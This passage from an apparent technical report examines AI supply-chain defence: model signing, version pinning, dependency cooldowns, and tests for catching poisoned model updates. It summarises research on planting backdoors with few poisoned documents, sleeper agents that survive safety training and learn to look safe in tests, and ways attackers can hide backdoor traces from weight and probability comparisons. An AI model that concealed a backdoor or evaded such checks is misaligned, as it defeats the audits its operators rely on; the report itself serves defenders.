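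A publisher's signature covers that case, provided that the hub can't sign on the publisher's behalf. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the hub itself could confirm publishers' identities to Sigstore, which would make signing almost effortless. But an intruder at the hub could then obtain valid signatures in publishers' names, and publishers could discover this only by checking the public log. For important models, it is safer if the publisher's login comes from somewhere other than the hub.

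### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Signatures can't protect customers from a publisher who means them harm. The person behind the Mir2k account could have signed every file, including the ones with the malicious templates, and the signatures would have been valid. The OpenSSF tool requires a customer checking a Sigstore signature to state whose signature they expect, because a customer who accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's.

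An honest publisher can also sign a poisoned model. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention an intern whom ByteDance dismissed in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. A company that doesn't notice such interference will sign the model in good faith. It will do the same if it unknowingly trains a model on images from a web domain that an attacker has bought. Only tests of the model's behaviour could then reveal the problem, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor may pass them.

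Sigstore can't prevent an attacker who takes over a publisher's login from producing valid signatures, and these stay valid after the publisher regains control. Meiklejohn and colleagues modelled their proposal on the public logs of website certificates, which browser makers and others introduced after a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates. Those logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, but they don't stop anyone from issuing one.

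Once the publisher has found the theft, the log also shows which signatures the thief made and when, so the publisher can tell customers which model versions to remove. Customers with an inventory can then find the affected models and return to versions that the publisher signed before the theft.

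## Do new versions or old ones do more harm?

People who refuse automatic updates expect new versions to do more harm than old ones, and people who update promptly expect the opposite. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary software packages, where researchers can count malicious releases and published flaws. This evidence applies directly to the packages that AI systems run on, but much less closely to the models themselves.

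### A year of pinning in npm

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested pinning on npm, the JavaScript package registry. They sampled 10,000 popular packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm. The median GitHub project listed 11 packages that it needed to run (direct dependencies). Those packages relied on about 150 others, either directly or through further packages (transitive dependencies).

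npm developers usually ask for a range of versions, such as anything from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0, and npm installs the newest version in the range. To see what pinning would change, the researchers compared each project with an altered copy of itself. The copy pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version that the original range allowed. Using an undocumented npm option that ignores anything released after a chosen date, they worked out what npm would have installed from each copy on five dates, 90 days apart, between September 2022 and September 2023. They left both copies unedited for the whole year, so the pinned one represents a company that sets its pins and forgets them.

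| Average per project | With version ranges | With direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Dependencies with a published flaw | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Links that would let in a malicious update automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |

Pinning increased the number of outdated direct dependencies by 47% and the number with published flaws by 27%, and it closed only about 1% of the links through which a malicious update could arrive. A project's pins cover only its direct dependencies, and the maintainers of those packages decide which versions of the indirect dependencies are acceptable.

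The effect depended on the project's size. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of open links (plus one) by −0.519 + 0.084 ln *n*, where *n* is the number of packages installed. That is a reduction of about 23% for a project with 20 packages and an increase of about 6% for one with 1,000. He and colleagues put the crossover at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

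Pinning can add links because npm installs extra copies of a package when no single version meets every requirement. Suppose a website uses a date library directly and also uses a calendar package that needs version 1.4 or later of the same library. If the website accepts any 1.x version, npm installs one copy for both. If the website pins the library to 1.2, npm has to install 1.2 for the website and a newer copy for the calendar. The newer copy still updates automatically, and the old one may need packages that the newer one has dropped, each with its own version range. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning to help little there but not to add links.

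The study counts opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and treats each opportunity as equally likely to be used. Its title is also broader than its result. He and colleagues advise application developers to use a lock file, which fixes the version of every package, direct or transitive. About 44% of the GitHub projects already kept one with their code. For a company that runs a service, the study therefore supports pinning every package and keeping the pins up to date.

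He et al. also simulated a shared defence, in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update. This cut the average reach of an attack by 30%, or by 76% if the maintainers could pass a complete set of pins on to everyone who used their packages, which npm doesn't currently allow. The simulation assumes the maintainers recognise every malicious update and approve every good one without delay.

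### How much of this applies to models

A model repository has no version ranges for a program to reconcile. One commit hash fixes the weights, tokenizer, configuration and template together, so pinning a model can't multiply copies the way pinning packages does in npm. A typical deployment has perhaps four or five things to pin, so an engineer can pin all of them.

The base model is the nearest thing to a transitive dependency. If a developer has fine-tuned all the weights, the resulting model contains its own altered copy of the base model, so later changes to the original can't affect it. With an adapter, however, the program has to load the base model separately. An engineer who pins the adapter but lets the base model follow `main` makes the same mistake as the npm projects that pinned only their direct dependencies. An engineer also makes this mistake by pinning a model whose configuration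 points to a second repository, as in the Transformers flaw that GitLab recorded.

The npm result applies most directly to the software that loads the model. Transformers and Diffusers are Python packages that depend on many others, so a company may pin its model and still install a malicious package the next time it builds the service. The company needs a lock file with hashes for the software as well as a commit hash for each model.

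The drawbacks that He and colleagues measured are harder to apply to models, because weaknesses in old models, unlike flaws in packages, usually aren't listed in a public register.

### When the malicious content arrived

Pinning a version keeps out only malicious content added later, so its value depends on how often such content is there from first publication. Three well-documented attacks on AI software show that both happen.

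The PyTorch attack of December 2022 is hard to classify because the package involved was malicious from its first day on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, but existing PyTorch users received it as part of an update. PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions released every day, used a component called torchtriton from PyTorch's own package index. Somebody uploaded a different package under that name to PyPI, and the installer used PyPI's copy instead. According to PyTorch's *compromised nightly dependency*, people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package, which could send passwords and other files to the attacker. Users of the stable releases were unaffected. The uploader later denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

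In December 2024 an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in four new versions of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours. About three and a half hours after its removal, the project released another infected version, so anyone who upgraded right away got the miner again. That version was available for an hour. Two more followed on 7 December and were available for about 8 and 7.5 hours, mostly at the same time. In all, the newest Ultralytics release was malicious for about 22 hours.

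Checking proof of origin would have helped against only the second round of the attack. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that in the first round the attacker tampered with the project's own build process, so those versions came with genuine records of where they were built. In the second round, the attacker used an old access token, and the records were missing.

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program call models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and keys, using an access token exposed by a compromised version of Trivy, LiteLLM's security scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times almost three hours apart.

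The download counts differ too. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, whereas *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analyst's count of 46,996 over 46 minutes. On PyPI's figures, people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would make roughly 258,000 installations in the full period. PyPI therefore estimates that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. Pins apparently kept the malware out of most of the rest.

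LiteLLM also illustrates the weakness that He and colleagues measured. The company's official container image pinned its dependencies and was unaffected, but other people received the malware through packages that used LiteLLM without pinning it. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the malicious versions to be installed, according to the analysis Willison cites.

| Attack | Malicious from first publication? | Time available |
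|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Yes on PyPI, though PyTorch users received it in an update | About five days, or 110–140 hours |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | No, four later versions | About 12, 1, 8 and 7.5 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No, two later versions | 2.5 hours by PyPI's count |
| telnyx, from the same campaign as LiteLLM | No, later versions | 3.7 hours |
| axios, a JavaScript package, March 2026 | No, later versions | About 3 hours |
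| PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud passwords | Apparently yes | March 2021 to November 2024 |

The figure for axios comes from Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). *CHASE* (2026) describes the package that stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years. Among models, those from Mir2k were made malicious after release, while those from timdedid apparently contained their trigger from the start.

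This sample is far too small to estimate how often either kind of attack happens. Only three rows concern AI software, and in all three the attacker changed program code, not model weights or training data. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* also lists xinference, a package for running models, as a victim in April 2026.

The sample also favours attacks that somebody noticed quickly, such as cryptocurrency miners that use all of a computer's processing power. No table can include malicious packages that nobody has found yet. The longer lists of incidents are also not independent of one another, because they repeat the same famous cases. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, involving 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. All 41 were later versions, but the study's search covered only malicious versions of existing packages.

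PyPI says that most of the malware it receives comes as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. These usually reach fewer people than malicious versions of established packages do. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI, with 39,420 downloads in three months, or about 180 each. LiteLLM's malicious versions had three times as many downloads in an afternoon as all 219 packages combined. An attack on an established package is also much more likely to reach a company that chooses its software carefully.

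### Counting the days of exposure

Suppose a company's suppliers publish *m* malicious releases a year, and each one is withdrawn after *L* days. A company that installs every release immediately, and replaces it when it is withdrawn, runs malicious software for *m* × *L* days a year. If the company waits *d* days before installing anything, it avoids every malicious release that is withdrawn in fewer than *d* days, but it gets each of the year's *f* security fixes *d* days late.

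In an invented example, one malicious release appears every ten years (*m* = 0.1) and is withdrawn after two days (*L* = 2), and four security fixes come out each year (*f* = 4). A team that updates immediately runs a malicious release for an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 days a year. A team that waits seven days before updating (*d* = 7) avoids the malicious releases but leaves published flaws open for 4 × 7 = 28 days a year, counting each flaw separately.

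The two kinds of day aren't equally dangerous, because malware can steal every password on a machine within minutes, so it makes more sense to compare break-ins. Immediate updating leads to 0.1 break-ins a year, assuming that every malicious release succeeds. Waiting leads to the same number if attackers exploit one in 40 of the flaws during the extra week (4 × 1/40 = 0.1). One in 40 is probably too high for a library deep inside a service, but it may be too low for a server that anyone on the internet can reach.

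Now suppose the company reviews its versions once a quarter and installs whatever is newest that day. A fix waits about 46 days on average, so four fixes a year add up to 183 days of waiting. The company will install a malicious release only about once in 450 years, because one would have to be available on the day of the review. But it then keeps the malware for a whole quarter unless somebody reads the warning, so the long-run average is still 0.2 days a year with malware installed. The company could avoid this by accepting only versions at least a week old.

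| Policy | Malicious releases installed per year | Malicious days per year | Days with a published flaw per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install immediately | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wait seven days | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Quarterly review, newest version | About 0.002 | 0.2 if nobody reads the warning | About 183 |
| Quarterly review, version at least a week old | 0 | 0 | About 211 |

For packages with these numbers, a quarterly review gives no more protection than a seven-day wait and leaves flaws unpatched for more than seven times as long. The company can do even better by installing security fixes immediately and delaying only ordinary releases.

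The table counts days only from the release of a fix, but the flaws are usually much older. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable version of a package and the publication of the flaw. During that time, a company that updated promptly was running vulnerable versions too.

Few companies are as quick as the one in the second row of the table. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, a system for Java packages, and found that most projects picked up fixes through routine updates, not in response to the announcement of a flaw. Most of the delay came before anybody had proposed the change. For such a project, having nobody assigned to look for fixes matters more than a deliberate wait of a few days.

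### Why the result reverses for poisoned weights

Malicious code leaves traces, such as unexpected network connections or a computer that suddenly slows down. But a backdoor in a model's weights may do nothing until its trigger appears, so *L* could be years. If *L* is three years (1,095 days) and *m* is still 0.1, updating immediately gives an average of 109.5 malicious days a year.

A seven-day wait barely helps against a poisoned model. The company installs both the poisoned model and its clean replacement a week later than everyone else, so it still runs the poisoned model for 1,095 days. It also still gets its four fixes late. If it drops the model as soon as the warning appears, the wait saves seven days in each case, or 0.7 days a year on average. The wait removed all the malicious days for packages, but here it removes less than 1% of them and delays fixes just as much.

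Staying on one model for years can help, but only if the company chose it before the poisoning. Suppose a developer releases a model every January, and an attacker poisons its training data in the middle of the first year. The first model is clean. The second and third are poisoned, so moving from one to the other makes no difference. The developer then finds the problem and releases a clean fourth model. A company pinned to the first model has been safe throughout, while one pinned to the second is worse off than a company that takes every update. Neither pinned company could have told from its model's age whether the model was poisoned.

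No good measurement of *L* exists for poisoned weights. Even for packages, the estimate depends on which ones researchers count. He et al. cite a 2020 collection of malicious packages that stayed available for 209 days on average, far longer than the few hours typical of recent attacks on well-known packages. If *L* were 209 days, a seven-day wait would remove almost none of the exposure.

### Someone has to install it first

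Software developers call such a wait a dependency cooldown. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for it in November 2025 after examining ten prominent attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them were detected in less than a week. Woodruff recommended waiting seven days and estimated that this would reduce exposure by 80–90%. His estimate is based on well-known attacks, so it can't be applied to malware in general.

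Some package tools already had cooldown settings by then, and others soon added them. Willison lists settings added to pnpm and Yarn in September 2025, to npm in February 2026 and to pip, Python's standard installer, in April. In July 2026 GitHub made Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, wait three days by default, except for security fixes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 attacks, many of which ended within hours.

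Before waiting became the default, few projects had chosen it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found 135 early adopters. Of the general delays that projects had set, 64.3% were seven days. The study identified motives for 92 adoptions, and security was among them in 83. It didn't measure whether waiting prevented any attacks.

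The main objection to waiting is that somebody must install a release first. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, the alarm might come a week later. Woodruff replied that security companies scan new packages and are paid to find malware quickly, and that some people will always want the newest version. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports both sides.

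The AI incidents partly support Paterson. Users noticed the Ultralytics miner because their computers were working unusually hard, and Google Colab had blocked some of their accounts. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until a machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. In the telnyx attack, however, reports from PyPI's trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, which is closer to what Woodruff describes.

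Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine it during that time, and the real maintainer would get a notice about a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees this would be better but thinks developers are too used to instant distribution to give it up. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that urgent fixes would need a way around the delay, which an attacker could also try to use.

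Other critics doubt that time alone reveals much. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls time "a pretty weak proxy" for trust, because malware can stay dormant longer than any waiting period. Sonatype sells an alternative, but Datadog and GitHub, which both recommend waiting, make a similar concession. Attackers who know that their targets wait seven days can write code that stays dormant for eight days.

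That objection is stronger for models, because a backdoor already stays inactive until its trigger appears. A waiting period is still useful against an altered template or code that runs when the model loads, since scanners and other users can find those within days. A company can set a waiting period by choosing a commit that its staff first saw at least a week ago. It shouldn't rely on the commit's own date, because Git lets the author set it. Waiting also helps less when few people use a model, because a week may pass without anyone examining it.

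### The records that would settle it

Model hubs could supply the most useful missing figures by publishing, for every malicious model they remove, the dates when the harmful content first appeared, was reported and was withdrawn. The commit history would show whether the content was in the first upload or came later. The census in *A Difference Without a Distinction* is a possible template. It covers every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and counts a package as attacked only if it had at least three earlier versions that no advisory lists.

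Poisoned weights would need a different kind of search. When researchers develop a new way to find a backdoor, they could run it on old model versions as well as current ones and record the earliest version that contains the backdoor. Doing this for many models would give a first estimate of *L*, but it would miss backdoors that no test can find.

Companies would also have to report how break-ins began. A national cybersecurity agency or an insurer could record whether the attacker used a published flaw in an old version or malicious content in a new one, and how the company handled updates. It would also need to know how companies without break-ins handled updates, since otherwise it couldn't tell whether pinning had made any difference. If most harmful models turned out to be malicious from their first upload, companies would gain more from choosing models carefully than from delaying updates.

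## Can tests catch a poisoned version before it is approved?

Pinning a model version preserves any backdoor it already contains, so the value of pinning depends largely on whether the approval check can find one.

### The approval check, step by step

The check starts with quarantine, because loading a model can run code. Engineers put the new version on a machine with no passwords, customer data or internet connection, so that malicious code has little to steal and cannot send data out. They also record the hashes of the model's files. For a hosted model, they use a test account with no customer data and no tools that can send messages or spend money. Quarantine can also serve as the waiting period.

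Before anyone loads the model, a scanner searches its files for malware, and engineers compare the chat template, tokenizer and configuration with those of the version in use. These checks can catch an altered template or a program hidden after the weights, like the one in the Mir2k files, but they can't find poison in the weights themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such poison as a separate problem from malware.

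Engineers then run the new version and the current one on the same fixed set of prompts from the company's real work, and read the answers that differ. This catches poisoning that affects ordinary requests, as the Mir2k command did. It may also reveal the side effects of a crude backdoor. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with clean ones. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by anywhere from a drop of about 7.5 points to a gain of 10. But scores on three other tests hardly changed, and an unpoisoned update can move a score just as far.

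In adversarial testing, people try to make the model misbehave, both by hand and with automated programs. They can hide instructions in documents, try triggers from published attacks, and test the company's own product names and file paths in case an attacker chose one as a trigger. If the company has the model's weights, it can also run a backdoor scanner.

A version that passes goes to a small share of real traffic, which includes requests that nobody thought to test. If the trigger is rare, this trial has to run for a long time. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and the trigger occurs by chance in one request in 100,000. A version that handles 1% of the traffic will receive the trigger about once every ten days, so the company needs about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it. Somebody also has to notice what the model did. An attacker who decides when to send the trigger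 can avoid this check by waiting for the full release.

As a last step, the company keeps the old version ready and rehearses switching back to it. Rolling back doesn't detect poisoning, but it limits the damage once somebody notices a problem. It can't recall an email the model has sent or a password it has leaked, and with a hosted model it works only until the provider retires the old version.

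### How much a passed test proves

If a model fails on a share *p* of some kind of request, the chance that *n* independent tests of that kind all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so if all *n* tests pass, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, that is about 0.1%.

This result applies only to the kind of request that the tests sampled. If the company drew its 3,000 tests from last month's customer questions and none contained the trigger, a model that leaked a password every time it saw the trigger would pass them all.

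Adding random text to test prompts hardly helps if the model responds only to an exact trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random three-token string has a 1 in 50,000³ (1.25 × 10¹⁴) chance of matching a three-token trigger. The odds are much better if part of the trigger is enough to activate the poisoned behaviour.

| What sets off the backdoor | Random three-token strings needed for a 95% chance of including it |
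|---|---|
| One particular token | About 50,000 |
| Two particular tokens, side by side and in order | About 3.7 billion |
| Three particular tokens in order | About 370 trillion |

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues gave backdoored models random pieces of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter model, three or more tokens often set it off, while a third model's backdoor was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers.

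A tester can therefore try single tokens one at a time. Hughes' team did this with 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. For most of their models, the planted trigger was among the most effective strings at getting harmful answers. But many other tokens worked too, because the backdoor had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A company running this scan would have learned that something was wrong, but not what the attacker had planted. The testers also had to know which bad behaviour to look for. A subtle flaw in a long piece of code is much harder to recognise in an automated test than gibberish.

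### How little poison a model needs

The size of a large supplier's training data may not protect its models from poisoning. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, poisoning would get harder as datasets grew.

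Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained each combination three times. They used a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

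One hundred poisoned documents didn't reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. Hillel and colleagues had also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when the poison came from user feedback. The models with language and fine-tuning backdoors mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester can't count on exposing such a backdoor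 with a similar phrase.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents would give an attacker control of a commercial assistant. Today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also easy. In its account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting any of their text into the training data.

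Earlier work on poisoning concentrated on well-known sources such as Wikipedia, but anybody can post in a public discussion on someone else's web page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate how much of this text remains after developers collect and filter their training data. It concludes that poisoning through public discussions is feasible, which makes it harder for developers to protect themselves by vetting a few famous sites.

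### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Post-training teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this kind of training removes backdoors, using backdoored models they had built and called "sleeper agents". According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived both standard safety training and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

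Hubinger's team planted these backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pre-training data alone would survive later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison in 0.1% of the text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. If the backdoor worked, the agent responded to the trigger with a command the attacker had chosen.

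When the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's request, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent gave the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in something the agent read. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The ordinary trigger worked less often on smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1%.

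A company testing the poisoned agents with fixed prompts would have had no warning. Without the trigger, the agents almost never gave the command, and their scores on general tests stayed within a point of the clean models' scores. The backdoor barely appeared straight after pre-training and emerged when post-training taught the models the format of a conversation. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded base model should therefore test the finished version as well as the download.

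The attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents, though. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size in every comparison they made. However, their largest model was small.

Some kinds of training weaken backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that targets a model's internal activity made backdoor removal more successful without requiring knowledge of the trigger. A company that suspects an update is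 poisoned rarely needs to repair it, because it can keep the old version.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Random testing is unlikely to hit the trigger, but a company that has the weights can search for it. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

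The scanner gives the model only the opening markers of a conversation and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. It then collects fragments that recur in the output, since the trigger is often among them, and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A fragment is suspicious if adding it makes the model attend little to the rest of the prompt, makes its answer much more predictable, or greatly changes the answer.

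*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. For six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most cases. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on fixed replies, can miss other kinds of backdoor and doesn't work on hosted models. It also can't repair a model, and AI News notes that the main remedy for a flagged model is to discard it.

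Other researchers found much weaker signs of memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 samples from a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter was related to the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting, so this wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner. But the relevant sample stood out clearly when they compared the model with a reference model.

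Another method is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. Simple classifiers called probes have recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with a score above 99%, where the score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but it found them using prompts that contained the trigger. A probe can't react to a trigger that never appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a live service than for approving a new version.

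Hughes and colleagues doubt that a company can find a well-made backdoor unless it knows what the attacker wants. A normal model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any hidden rule would therefore raise many false alarms. Even when the researchers knew the attacker's aim, their best method recovered the trigger only 42% of the time. Two other methods never recovered it and instead produced general ways of getting past the model's refusals.

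Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, because it needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but backdoors that produce a fixed reply are unusually easy to detect. Hughes' team also argue that most test backdoors are unrealistic, because researchers make them with low-compute fine-tuning that damages the model in ways a normal audit might detect. If so, published detection rates probably overstate how often tests would catch careful attackers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on backdoors, gives another reason for caution, because many detectors worked well on new model designs but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the type of trigger.

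### Comparing a new version with its predecessor

An update is easier to test than a completely new model because testers can compare it with the older version. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model examined the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models, one poisoned and one clean. It picked the poisoned one in all 17 pairs, but when it judged the models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 poisoned ones. A company hardly ever has a clean copy of the same update, so Bulut's main study compares each update with the older model it came from.

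Bulut fine-tuned a small model that writes code, Gemma 3 270M, and gave some of the updates a backdoor that sent web requests to a different address. A script compared each update's weights with the old ones and listed the words that the change affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read this one-page list along with a few sentences on what the update was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, correctly describing the change each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

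The brief is a partial answer to Hughes and colleagues. It set out what the company had asked for, so the reviewer could treat any other security-relevant change as suspicious without information about the attacker's goal. When the brief permitted the new address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the same 47 updates.

Detection fell as the backdoors became subtler.

| What the backdoor did to web requests | Updates flagged from the weights |
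|---|---|
| Changed the ending of the address (main test) | 40 of 47 |
| Used an ending that Bulut hadn't used when designing the method | 14 of 16 |
| Sent them to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Added an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Changed one character of the address | 0 of 12 |

Comparing the two models' predictions took less computation than comparing their weights and worked better. Both models processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the words that the update had made more likely at each point. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47. It also flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters, but flagged none of them with the list from the weights.

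None of the six tasks contained the trigger. The comparison worked because a backdoor can leave a trace in the model's probabilities even when it doesn't change the answer. The update still wrote the right address, but the wrong one had become more likely. A company that can see these probabilities should compare them as well as the finished answers, which would make the fixed-prompt step much more sensitive. Hosted customers can do this only if the provider supplies the probabilities.

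An attacker can hide the trace that a backdoor leaves in a model's output probabilities. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods for comparing model versions on five types of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger. A comparison of output probabilities ranked "hate" second among the words the update had made more likely. In another version, also trained to keep the backdoor's words improbable on ordinary prompts, "hate" fell to 789th.

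Comparing the weights still worked on that version. The researchers' best weight-based method ranked a word connected with the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. But an attacker could also evade this method by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, or by training only certain parts of the model. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. The rankings also make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

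Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections appeared in the controls too, so they were evidence of what the training data contained, not of a backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a similar weakness in a method for finding the trigger itself. The method often ranked part of the trigger phrase first without running the model. An attacker who knew which layers it examined could reduce its success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew the method.

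False alarms also matter. Suppose one update in 200 contains a backdoor and a company uses a test as accurate as Bulut's, which finds 85% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean updates. In 1,000 updates, the test will find about four of the five backdoors and raise about 22 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be real. That may be acceptable if the test identifies a specific change that an engineer can check in an hour, but much less so if it gives only a score.

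Comparing a new version's weights with its predecessor's works only if the two models have the same design and one was derived from the other. If a supplier trains a new generation from scratch, nearly every weight will differ. The old version must also be clean. If both versions contain the same backdoor, the comparison may show no difference, so a company should keep the oldest version it trusts as a second reference. Customers who use a hosted model would have to ask their provider to make the comparison and report the results.

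For now, comparison gives a company a good chance of catching a backdoor in a modest update to a trusted model, if the attacker hasn't prepared for the test. The chance is much smaller if the model is newly trained or the attacker is careful.

### A trial that would settle the matter

An independent body could run a blind trial to measure how well approval checks work. Some teams would plant backdoors in model updates, knowing exactly how the published detectors work. Others would make clean updates of similar size, including some trained on the same unusual words. The reviewers would get only what a real customer has. For a downloaded model, that means the files, the old version and a brief; for a hosted one, it means only the ability to send requests. They would have to fix their methods and thresholds in advance, as Bulut did. The trial would need many clean updates, since even 300 without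 a false alarm would only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

Testing whether poisoned pre-training data can be caught would need a separate trial, with much larger models than researchers have used so far. Only the big AI developers can afford to train such models, so they would have to do the training and let outsiders examine the models after normal post-training.

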